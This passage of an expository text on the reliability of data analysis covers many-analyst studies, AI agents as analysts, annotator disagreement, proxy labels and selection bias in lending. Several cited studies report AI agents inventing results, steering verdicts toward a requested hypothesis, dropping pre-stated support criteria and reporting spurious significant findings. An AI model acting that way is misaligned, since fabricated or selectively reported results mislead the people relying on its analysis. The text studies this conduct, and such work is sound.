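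In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues gave 164 finance teams the same data and six hypotheses to test. The spread between the teams' estimates was about as large as the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty from sampling. The teams underestimated this spread, and it shrank after peer feedback.

Organisers of many-analyst studies may favour questions on which analysts are likely to disagree. To avoid this, Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, started from a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and collected 504 independent reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original effect size, but 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study. Another 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. Analysts therefore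 seem to disagree often about the size of an effect, but they rarely find the opposite effect. The reanalysts had the original papers, which may have drawn them towards the published result. Those who rated their own expertise higher were no more likely to agree with the original study.

### Agents given the same question

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with AI agents. They used data from the red-card study, from an experiment on whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and from American election surveys on television news and political consistency. They told the agents exactly which quantity to estimate, so they could not differ over the target. The agents ran on four language models and worked under five sets of instructions, or personas. A separate AI auditor read each run's transcript and rejected runs with invented results,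 the wrong quantity or unsuitable statistics. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed.

The passing runs still disagreed. On the election surveys, their estimates ranged from negative to positive. The specification curve shows that the agents adjusted for different numbers of variables, used different kinds of regression, and had different ways of calculating errors and pooling the survey years.

The personas strongly affected the conclusions. On the election surveys, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher under the most confirmation-seeking persona than under the most sceptical one. On the programming experiment, it was 66 points higher. However, the confirmation-seeking persona told agents to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means. The auditor rejected 57% of its runs, compared with 23% under neutral instructions, and excluding the rejected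 runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Merely describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect.

Researchers disagree about whether a stated belief is enough to steer an agent. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the immigration data and a short paragraph of pro- or anti-immigration views, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its result. The average gap between the two groups was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. The gap between the agent groups was close to zero in the first round, grew as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and grew again when they chose what to report. Part of it remained after the team shuffled the immigration figures to remove any relation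 to attitudes.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and found that a stated anti-immigration belief did not detectably change the estimates or verdicts of two agents, Claude Code and Codex. The studies' designs may explain the different results. Miao and colleagues required each agent to choose one result from 100, which leaves a lot of room for selection, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run. The two studies also used different language models.

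An explicit request had a much larger effect on one of the two agents. When Alizadeh and colleagues asked for the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code declared support for it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, while Codex went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, so someone who checked only those would have missed the change in its conclusions. It also often left out the rule for what would count as support, which it had tended to write down in advance under neutral instructions.

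### When one choice explains most of the spread

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed per year. For each question, they measured the range that contained the middle half of the estimates, and looked for the single choice that explained most of the variation:

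| What changed over time | Range of middle half (percentage points a year) | Most important choice | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading volume | 10.69 | Dollars or shares | 95% |
| Gap between quoted buying and selling prices | 0.43 | Logarithms or plain values | 88% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | 10.34 | Which measure | 62% |
| Volatility | 0.54 | Logarithms or plain values | 21% |
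| Market efficiency | 2.43 | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
| Part of the price gap that traders earn | 5.28 | How to weight trades | 14% |

One choice explained more than half the variation for three of the six questions. The typical agent that measured volume in dollars found a rise of 6.1% a year, while the typical agent that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both answers can be right, because share prices rose over the period. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half of the estimates spanned at most 0.25 points. Neither measure is a decoy like the ones in *Ambig-DS*, and a more skilled agent still could not tell which one the person asking had in mind.

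Gao and Xiao then tested whether the agents would converge after each report received two written reviews from other agents. Afterwards 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the range changed by less than 11% on every question, and estimates were somewhat more likely to move away from the median than towards it. The spread among the human finance teams, by contrast, fell after peer feedback.

After the agents read the five top-rated reports, the range fell by 80% to 99% among those that ended up using the same kind of measure. The way they switched measures suggests imitation. For volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. If the reports had contained a good argument for one measure, most of the switching should have been in one direction.

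### Whether automation removes disagreement

Automation can make analyses agree without making them more correct. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, 34 of them measured volume in shares, and the range fell from 10.7 to 1.7 points. A company that used only Codex would see near-unanimous agreement that volume had fallen, and might never learn that volume in dollars had risen. Agents running the same Claude model also tended to choose the same method. To measure market efficiency, 87% of agents on the smaller model, Sonnet, used one family of measures, and every agent on the larger model, Opus, used another.

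The agents also explored fewer approaches than people do. All 150 Claude agents fitted a straight-line trend, whereas 58% of the human finance teams had calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which no agent did. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to fit trends. Still, a team that replaced its analysts with copies of one agent could easily think a question was settled when the copies agreed only because they shared a habit.

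### Listing the choices and screening them

Gao and Xiao concluded that additional agents mostly find the same analytic choices again. They built a system that lists these choices once and tests them systematically, and applied it to ten published studies from a management journal.

One agent reproduces the published estimates from the original data. Another lists every plausible option at each decision point in the analysis, between 138 and 266 options per paper. A separate agent rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. It considers whether the option measures what the paper claims to study, whether the statistics suit the research design, and whether the option duplicates another. It also picks the significance test before anyone calculates an alternative estimate, so the results cannot influence the choice. Further agents write and check the code for the selected combinations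 of options. The median cost was $56 per paper.

A specification supports the published conclusion if its estimate has the published direction and is significant. Gao and Xiao repeated the whole procedure with a model from OpenAI. The results for seven of the papers, which they anonymised, were as follows:

| Paper | Same direction as published (Claude) | Supports the conclusion (Claude) | Supports the conclusion (OpenAI) |
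|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| C | 95% | 3% | 6% |
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| E | 22% | 0% | 0% |
| H | 77% | 0% | 38% |
| I | 64% | 10% | 46% |
| J | 93% | 47% | 0% |

The direction of a published effect usually held up better than its statistical significance. All 216 specifications for paper A produced an effect in the published direction, but the typical effect was about half the published size after the agents removed unsuitable control variables. Five of the ten papers contained a claim about robustness or a diagnostic check that their own data did not support.

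The percentages can mislead. Paper J looks fairly robust at 47%, but 90 of its 91 supporting specifications also showed an "effect" before the event that supposedly caused it. The two systems reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. On A, D and H they disagreed about which significance test to use, and on I the OpenAI model never proposed an adjustment that the Claude system treated as essential. The ten papers were not a random sample, so the results do not show how often published findings are fragile.

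### Telling choices from errors

Some of the variation in these studies comes from mistakes. Paper C studied a treatment that reached whole areas at once, but calculated the uncertainty as if smaller units within an area had provided separate evidence. When the agents corrected the calculation, the p-value rose from the published value of below 0.001 to 0.150. Standard statistical theory covers this case, so a better analyst would have avoided the problem. Three models independently made the same correction on paper B, which raised a similar issue.

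Machines can be good at finding errors of this kind. In the ten assessments, the agents that checked code recorded five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy and about 40 other major problems. One agent had described an invalid shuffling procedure as a randomisation test. Another had built a check for false effects, but the real effect contaminated it. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. The checking agents caught them before people reviewed the work, so nobody knows whether the human reviewers would have missed them.

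This also helps explain why code review worked when peer review of the market reports did not. A reviewer can show that a program doesn't run the test it is supposed to run, but can't establish by checking that "volume" means shares.

Other disagreements depend on facts missing from the data. Two of Miao and colleagues' agents saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and support for welfare. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence of an effect, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between the countries. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what else differs between the countries, which a survey may not record.

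Errors are easiest to identify when the researchers know the true answer. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) generated data with no real effects and asked four agents for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. With a single test chosen in advance, the figure would be about 5%. Each reported test might be reasonable on its own, but its p-value is misleading if the agent chose the test after looking at the results.

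The size of this distortion can be estimated, because an agent can be reset and run again. Let $q$ be the analysis the agent chose and $p$ its reported p-value. If there is no effect, a valid test fixed in advance gives a p-value $p_q$ of $p$ or lower with probability $p$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(p_q \le p \mid \text{agent chose } q) = p \times \frac{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q \mid p_q \le p)}{\Pr(\text{agent chooses } q)} = \lambda p.$$

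The multiplier $\lambda$ measures how much more often the agent chooses the analysis when its result looks good. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate it by rerunning the agent on many subsamples of the data. Suppose the agent picks an analysis in 25% of all subsamples but in 60% of those where the result looks at least as favourable as the original. Then $\lambda$ is 2.4, and multiplying a reported p-value of 0.03 by it gives 0.072, which is no longer significant. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. It requires the agent to behave consistently across reruns, and it does not test whether the agent chose a suitable analysis.

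### What human judgement can settle

The human studies give little reason to think that using experts would remove disagreement. Experts on the red-card question disagreed about as much as everyone else. Experts also have trouble judging from a report whether an analysis is sound. Miao and colleagues showed 40 of their agents' analyses, with opposing conclusions, to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field. At least two of the three reviewers found no major error in 78% of the analyses, and the reviewers agreed little with one another, scoring 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

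People can settle a disagreement between analyses when they have the authority to say what the question means or know something that the data leave out. For example, an investor who wants to know how much money changes hands can say that "volume" means dollar volume, without any expertise in statistics.

A multiverse analysis can show which decisions of this kind matter. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 specifications for the immigration question that had passed an AI review, and 71% of the estimates were negative. A large majority of the estimates based on the number of immigrants already living in a country were negative, while those based on new arrivals tended to be positive. The 71% depends on how many specifications of each kind the agents happened to produce, so it is not the probability that immigration reduces support for welfare. More specifications based on new arrivals would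 probably lower it.

The blog post *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (2026) warns against using multiverse analysis as "a data-driven way to defer hard decisions". A researcher whose theory is about newcomers arriving should drop the specifications that count long-settled residents, even if that removes most of the specification curve.

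## Labels that people dispute and labels that stand in for something else

Supervised learning treats the recorded outcomes as true. This is nearly right for missed appointments, at least once the manager has defined "missed". But suppose the clinic also wants software to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Somebody must first read a few thousand old messages and mark each one urgent or routine. Practitioners call these answers labels and the people who supply them annotators. Two annotators may well give the same message different labels.

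A label can also be undisputed and still measure the wrong thing. A proxy label records a quantity that stands in for the one that matters, such as the money spent on a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is.

### Why annotators disagree

A nurse may mark an urgent message as routine because she misread it or misunderstood the instructions. She would probably correct this error on a second look. Two careful nurses may also disagree about a message that reads only "my chest feels tight again", because it leaves out how long the tightness lasts and each of them has to guess. Or they may have all the facts but apply different standards, with one calling a message urgent if harm is possible and the other only if harm is likely.

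These causes match the three causes of failure described earlier. Errors come from missing skill, and training and spot checks reduce them. A phone call to the patient supplies missing information. But if the nurses' standards differ, someone responsible for the service has to choose which standard to use.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, similarly divide the reasons annotators disagree when they label chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Some annotators misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request along with the reply. Others face an unclear rule, such as a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. Still others hold different values. The last two causes overlap, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

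An experiment in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) suggests how much an unclear rule can lower agreement between labellers. Nakamura, Tan and Yean separately labelled 100 political texts according to whether they discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their agreement was about 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they wrote clearer definitions, with guidance for mixed cases, and labelled the same texts again, agreement rose to 0.64. Writing the new rules and seeing the texts twice may have helped them, but several language models also agreed with them much more under the new instructions.

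### What a majority vote hides

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask several annotators and keep the most common answer. This works well against scattered errors. With two possible labels, if three annotators each make independent errors on 10% of items, their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But a vote hides real divisions of opinion.

Suppose every nurse gives the same label to half of the clinic's messages, while the other half split the nurses 60 to 40. A model that gives one answer per message does best by always siding with the majority. Its expected agreement with a randomly chosen nurse is then

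$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.80.$$

No model can do better than 80%, but this model will score 100% on a test set that keeps only the majority labels. A nurse would dispute one in five of its answers, yet the manager would reasonably read the score as near-perfect agreement with her staff.

The vote is also unreliable when few people take part. With five nurses per message, the answer favored by 40% of nurses wins the vote on about 32% of split messages by chance. A model that always gave the answer most nurses would choose would score about 84% on those labels, and anything above that would be due to luck.

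Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, found many such unstable majorities in well-known language datasets. The original annotators had read a short description and decided whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Nie and colleagues collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, including about 3,100 on which only three of the original five annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of these disputed items in one dataset and 32% in another, which is about 4% and 5% of the full datasets.

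In one case, three of the five original annotators judged that a woman wearing headphones was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose "neither". Another item, about whether a person gliding under a parachute was "falling to safety", split the new annotators 50 to 50. Carelessness probably doesn't explain most of this disagreement, because Nie and colleagues screened annotators with easy items and kept testing them with hidden ones. The best models of the time were nearly perfect on items with high agreement but barely beat guessing on those with low agreement.

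### Keeping the disagreement

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, such as 0.6 for urgent and 0.4 for routine. A hard label records only "urgent". To train on soft labels, developers can minimise the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_c p_{\text{hum}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_\theta(c \mid x),$$

where $p_{\text{hum}}$ is the share of people who give item $x$ the label $c$ and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for that label. For a message that splits the nurses 60 to 40, a model that gives "urgent" a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85, while one that gives it 0.6 has a loss of 0.67. Under the hard label, the order reverses and the overconfident model has the lower loss, 0.01 against 0.51.

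Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 judgements for each of 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The photographs measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so much of the disagreement probably came from too little evidence. They trained eight types of image-recognition network on soft labels, which record how people's judgements were split, and again on the original hard labels, which give each photograph a single class. Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photographs, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on less similar ones, such as zebras to be classified as horses. These gains were small, but the networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong.

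Soft labels don't preserve who disagreed with whom. If the night nurses always apply a stricter standard than the day nurses, a label of 0.6 looks like uncertainty about the message when it reflects two consistent standards. Developers can avoid this by modelling each annotator separately. Oesterling and colleagues convert a text into a list showing which of 483 concepts, such as ammunition, it contains. They then fit a simple rule for each annotator that predicts "unsafe" from those concepts. The prediction for annotator $k$ is $f^k(g(x))$, where $g$ converts the text $x$ into the same list for everyone and $f^k$ is that annotator's rule.

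These rules predicted the labels of AI annotators with over 80% accuracy. When Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to human labels of chatbot conversations, they found that safety priorities differed systematically between demographic groups. A majority vote would have hidden these differences. The method can show that standards differ, but the developer must still decide whose standard the product will follow.

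### Language models as annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly get labels from language models. Nakamura and colleagues took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and compared labels from 13 models with labels from three members of their own team. On the seven tasks where the three people agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven tasks, the people's agreement was 0.28, and the same 12 models agreed with them at between 0.29 and 0.44. The three people had not trained together, so a practised team might have agreed more. Still, a recent model's label was about as close to one person's label as another person's would have been.

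Replacing a whole group of annotators is harder. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label items from Nie and colleagues' datasets and compared the spread of their answers with that of the 100 human labels. They then estimated how many randomly chosen people it would take to come equally close to the human spread.

Suppose the true shares for a message are 0.6 for "urgent" and 0.4 for the other label. One nurse's label has an expected squared distance of 0.48 from these shares, and the average of $m$ nurses' labels has $0.48/m$. If all 32 models answer "urgent", their squared distance is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$. The whole panel is therefore as close to the true shares as the average label of 0.48 / 0.32 = 1.5 nurses.

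On the three language tasks, the real panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people. On a task about toxic comments, a panel of 32 was equivalent to 1.5. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise the first three figures to at most 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7, because the models tend to make the same errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes such shared errors to overlapping training data, similar designs and reused prompts.

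Another approach is to ask one model what share of people would choose each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using five datasets covering hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. On items where between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, the best language-model setups missed the true share by 16 to 18 percentage points on four datasets. Always answering "50%" would have missed by at most 17 points on these items. A much smaller model trained on thousands of human labels missed by 9 to 15 points on the same four datasets, though it did worse than the best language models on hate speech.

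Models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer did worse than their ordinary counterparts on these divided items. Ni and colleagues read a sample of the outputs and found that the reasoning models usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Newer models may do better. Human ratings also remain useful for correcting a model. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) uses them to adjust a model's internal state and bring its answers closer to the spread of human ratings.

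Models are more useful for finding the items that people dispute. In Nakamura and colleagues' tests, two randomly chosen models disagreed about 8% of the time on texts where the three people were unanimous and about 24% on texts where the people split. A clinic could therefore use several models to choose which messages its nurses should discuss, even though the models' votes would poorly predict how the nurses would split.

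### Health costs in place of health needs

A model can also fail when nobody disputes the labels. In a well-known example, American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex health needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used algorithm with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

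The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race as an input. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of predicted risk for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later incurred costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

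This happened because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on barriers such as transport and childcare, and on distrust and discrimination in medical care. Since less care produced lower costs, an accurate prediction of costs had to understate Black patients' needs.

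To measure the effect on the programme, they simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which an algorithm would have to predict, so a replacement algorithm would probably raise the share by less.

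Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on the same inputs, changing only the label. The results below describe the patients that each model placed in the top 3% for risk:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
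| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same risk scores. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it kept the inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

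### How a better score can mean a worse result

An AutoML system that received the cost column and a cost-based score would have chosen the first model in the table, which captured the most costs and the fewest illnesses. More computing power would not have changed this preference. To see why, write the recorded cost as $c = n - b$, where $n$ is the cost of the care a patient needs and $b$ is the cost of needed care that the patient doesn't get. The best prediction of cost from the inputs $x$ is

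$$\mathbb{E}[c \mid x] = \mathbb{E}[n \mid x] - \mathbb{E}[b \mid x].$$

A search can improve its score by predicting needs better, which helps patients, or by predicting who goes without care, which moves those patients down the list.

Suppose a programme has two places for four patients. Ana has 7 illnesses and will cost £5,000, Ben has 6 and will cost £4,000, Cara has 4 and will cost £9,000, and Dev has 3 and will cost £7,000. A search might produce these three models in turn:

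| Model | Patients selected | Share of costs captured (validation score) | Share of illnesses captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ana and Ben | 36% | 65% |
| Second | Ana and Cara | 56% | 55% |
| Third | Cara and Dev | 64% | 35% |

The validation score rises at each step while the programme reaches less of the illness it exists to treat. Fresh test data would not reveal the problem, because they would contain the same cost column. These numbers are invented, and they make the conflict stronger than usual. When a proxy ranks people in nearly the same order as the true target, predicting the proxy better will mostly help. Obermeyer and colleagues compared different labels, not successive models from one search, so their results do not show when further optimising the prediction of costs begins to do harm.

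### What software can detect

Software can list identical messages with different labels, find annotators who often contradict their colleagues, and flag items on which several models disagree. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using these checks to choose which texts people should review, then improving the instructions until clearer wording resolves no more disputes.

For the disputes that remain, they suggest reporting a range. If $A_i$ is 1 for an ambiguous item and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{Y}_i$ is the label of item $i$, the share of positive items among $N$ lies between

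$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[(1-A_i)\hat{Y}_i + A_i\big].$$

If 300 of 1,000 messages are clearly urgent and another 100 are ambiguous, between 30% and 40% are urgent. This assumes that the unambiguous messages are labeled correctly.

The cost labels would have passed these checks, because insurers record payments carefully and two people reading the same bill would write down the same amount. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the risk scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings. Software can easily make such a comparison once somebody has chosen the second measure, but choosing it requires knowing that a bill reflects the care a patient received, which may be less than the patient needed.

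A data-science agent might know this from its training and warn the hospital. To do more than warn, it would need health measurements or someone familiar with how local patients get care. Recorded chronic conditions, the obvious replacement label, have weaknesses too, since doctors can record them only for patients they see. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* therefore asks developers to judge whether the target is a suitable proxy for patients' outcomes or needs.

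### People are biased too

One objection to relying on people is that people chose the cost label, and that choice was standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. Many specialists had therefore accepted the proxy before Obermeyer and colleagues compared it with patients' health.

Individual human annotators are not more reliable than language models by default. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 online workers, who agreed with the three researchers less than recent language models did. The team sees little reason to prefer even attentive human annotators to capable models on quality alone. This conclusion is fair when both follow the same written rule. But agreement between people and models cannot reveal a bias they share or show that the rule measures the right thing.

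Doctors at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied could correct the algorithm's selections, because they saw more information about the patients it referred. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar risk scores would have produced 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so the doctors' judgement may not account for the whole shortfall. Ignoring the original scores and using a model trained on chronic conditions to select patients would have raised the share to 29.2%.

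## Samples that leave cases out and data that leak the answer

The hospital in the last example had a cost on record for every patient, but a lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its data contain no outcomes for anyone it refused. This can cause selection bias, the error that arises when the cases in a dataset differ from those in deployment because of how they got into the dataset.

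Leakage occurs when the data contain information about the answer that the model will not have once it is in use. Leakage and samples that leave cases out can both make a validation score far too high, and neither produces an error message.

The mildest kind of selection bias affects groups that are present in the data but rare. Suppose 95% of a lender's past borrowers were employees and 5% were self-employed, and a model is wrong about 5% of the employees and 30% of the self-employed. Its overall error rate is 6.25%, which looks fine. If the lender starts advertising to the self-employed and they become half of its customers, the error rate rises to 17.5%. An AutoML search would do little about this, because cutting the error on employees from 5% to 4% lowers the original overall error rate by 0.95 points, while halving the error on the self-employed lowers it by only 0.75. Still, calculating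 the error separately for each group will reveal the problem, and more records of self-employed borrowers would help fix it.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Selective labels are harder to deal with. They arise when past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, give the examples of approved borrowers, hired applicants and patients who receive a diagnostic test.

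Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600, of whom 10% default, and refuses the other 400. If $r$ is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, the default rate among all applicants is

$$0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times r.$$

Nobody knows $r$. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate is 6%, and if all of them would have, it is 46%. The data are consistent with every value in between. A million applications with the same proportions would leave the same range, because the refused applicants' outcomes would still be unknown.

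Only assumptions can narrow the range. If the loan officers had some skill, the refused applicants would have defaulted at least as often as the approved ones, which raises the lower end to 10%. If at most half of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the upper end falls to 26%. Both assumptions are plausible, but they concern people whose repayments nobody observed. A lender that reports 10% also assumes, much less plausibly, that the refused applicants were no riskier than the approved ones.

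### Estimating performance on the missing cases

A stronger assumption gives a single number. Suppose the applications record whether each person has regular earnings:

| Earnings | Applicants | Approved | Defaults among approved | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 600 | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Irregular | 400 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

If refused applicants would have defaulted as often as approved applicants with the same kind of earnings, the lender should expect 36 defaults among the 600 applicants with regular earnings and 120 among the 400 with irregular earnings, or 15.6% overall. Weighting the approved applicants gives the same result. Each one with regular earnings counts as 600/500 = 1.2 applicants, and each one with irregular earnings counts as four.

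A model that predicts that everybody will repay is wrong whenever someone defaults, so its error rate is 10% on the recorded outcomes but 15.6% on all applicants. If the lender opens a branch in a town where 70% of applicants have irregular earnings, the expected error rate there is 0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 30% = 22.8%.

Ulichney and Coston prove a general version of this calculation for any model and loss function. The expected loss in the deployment population is

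$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(X)\,w(X)\,D\,L\big],$$

where the average runs over the original population $S$. The first weight, $v(X)$, is how common the inputs $X$ are in the deployment population $T$ divided by how common they are in the original one. The second, $w(X)$, is 1 divided by the probability that someone recorded the outcome of a case with those inputs. $D$ is 1 if someone did record it and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the model's loss. For an approved applicant with irregular earnings, the weights are 0.7/0.4 = 1.75 and 1/0.25 = 4, so this one applicant counts seven times.

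The formula needs four assumptions, which for the lender are:

1. Among applicants with the same recorded inputs, approval had nothing to do with who would actually repay.
2. Applicants with the same inputs are equally likely to default in both towns.
3. Every kind of applicant had some chance of approval.
4. No kind of applicant is vastly more common in the new town than in the old one.

The lender's data can partly test the third assumption but not the first two. Suppose the officers interviewed people with irregular earnings and turned down those who seemed evasive, without recording this. The refused applicants in that group might then have defaulted at a rate of 60%, which would make the true overall rate 24.6% instead of 15.6% without changing the table.

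The first and third assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. If the officers followed a strict written rule, the lender knows that nothing unrecorded affected their decisions, but the rule leaves some kinds of applicant with no approvals. Officers who use their discretion will approve a few applicants of every kind, but often for reasons nobody recorded.

Real applications contain dozens of inputs, so the lender would have to estimate the weights with a statistical model, and a few cases with huge weights could dominate the result. Ulichney and Coston's estimator is less sensitive to these problems. It first predicts the model's loss from the inputs and averages the predictions over the deployment population. It then uses the recorded outcomes to add a weighted correction for errors in the predictions. The remaining bias depends on the error in the predicted losses multiplied by the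 error in the weights. If each is about 10% off, the result is off by roughly 1%.

They tested the estimator on intensive care records from four American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at the other three, where patients differed in age and ethnicity. In the first test, they simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error, and their estimator had the least bias at all three hospitals. Methods that corrected only for the missing outcomes, or only for the different patients, could give estimates far from the true error.

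The second test used real laboratory results, which exist only for patients whose doctors ordered them. For one blood test, the error measured at the original hospital was well below the new estimates for two of the other hospitals. It is not certain which figure is right, because there are no results for untested patients to check against.

Finally, they violated the assumptions one at a time in artificial data. When an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of recording it, every method, including theirs, became more biased as the factor grew stronger. The same happened when the relation between inputs and outcomes differed between the two populations.

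### When a model's decisions shape its next training data

The problem can get worse once a model makes the decisions, because the lender will train the next model on the loans that this one approved.

Suppose an automated system stops lending to any group whose recorded default rate exceeds 20%. A new group of customers has a true default rate of 15%, so the lender should keep lending to them. But there is an 18% chance that at least three of the first ten borrowers default. The system then refuses the whole group permanently, because it records no further outcomes that could correct the mistake. If the first ten borrowers instead do unusually well, the lender keeps lending and soon has enough data to correct its estimate.

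Retraining on fresh data does not help, since none of the fresh data concern the excluded group. Validation does not help for the same reason. Ulichney and Coston describe the same risk in hospitals, where a prediction tool may influence which patients get the test that would reveal whether its prediction was right. (Predictions can also change how people behave, which is a separate problem.)

The lender can break the loop by approving some applicants at random. In the earlier example, it might lend to 100 of the 400 people it would normally refuse. If 25 of them default, the estimated default rate for all 1,000 applicants is 16%, with a margin of error of about three points either way. This narrows the range from 40 points to about six without any of the four assumptions. Software could run this trial, but somebody at the lender has to accept the 25 bad loans. In other settings a random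 trial would do too much harm; a court, for example, can hardly release defendants at random to improve a model.

### What fairness constraints can do

Some AutoML systems can search for a model that is both accurate and fair by a chosen measure. For example, let $a_1(f)$ and $a_2(f)$ be the shares of creditworthy applicants in two groups that the model $f$ approves. The search then minimises the average loss subject to

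$$|a_1(f) - a_2(f)| \le 0.02.$$

A model tuned only for accuracy may treat two groups very differently when another model, almost as accurate, would not. An automated search that also measures fairness can find the second model. Weerts and colleagues argue in *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) that tools for this kind of search would let subject experts state what they want to achieve without having to program it. They also warn that many existing methods assume that optimising an extra fairness measure will produce fair outcomes, when "reality is much more complex".

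The measures conflict. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those applicants. This satisfies the constraint above but breaks a rule that both groups should have the same approval rate, so someone has to choose between the two. A search can also satisfy the constraint by refusing more creditworthy people in the favoured group, without helping anyone.

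Selective labels also make fairness hard to measure, because the lender can only compare groups on the outcomes it has. Suppose each group contains 100 creditworthy applicants, and officers approved 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. A new model approves 90% of those recorded borrowers in each group, 72 and 36 people, and refuses everyone the officers refused. The measured gap is zero, but the real approval rates for creditworthy applicants are 72% and 36%. An automated constraint would miss this difference because it can only equalise rates across recorded outcomes. Ulichney and Coston point out that past decisions may hide outcomes for the groups that unfair decisions harm most.

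### How answers leak into the data

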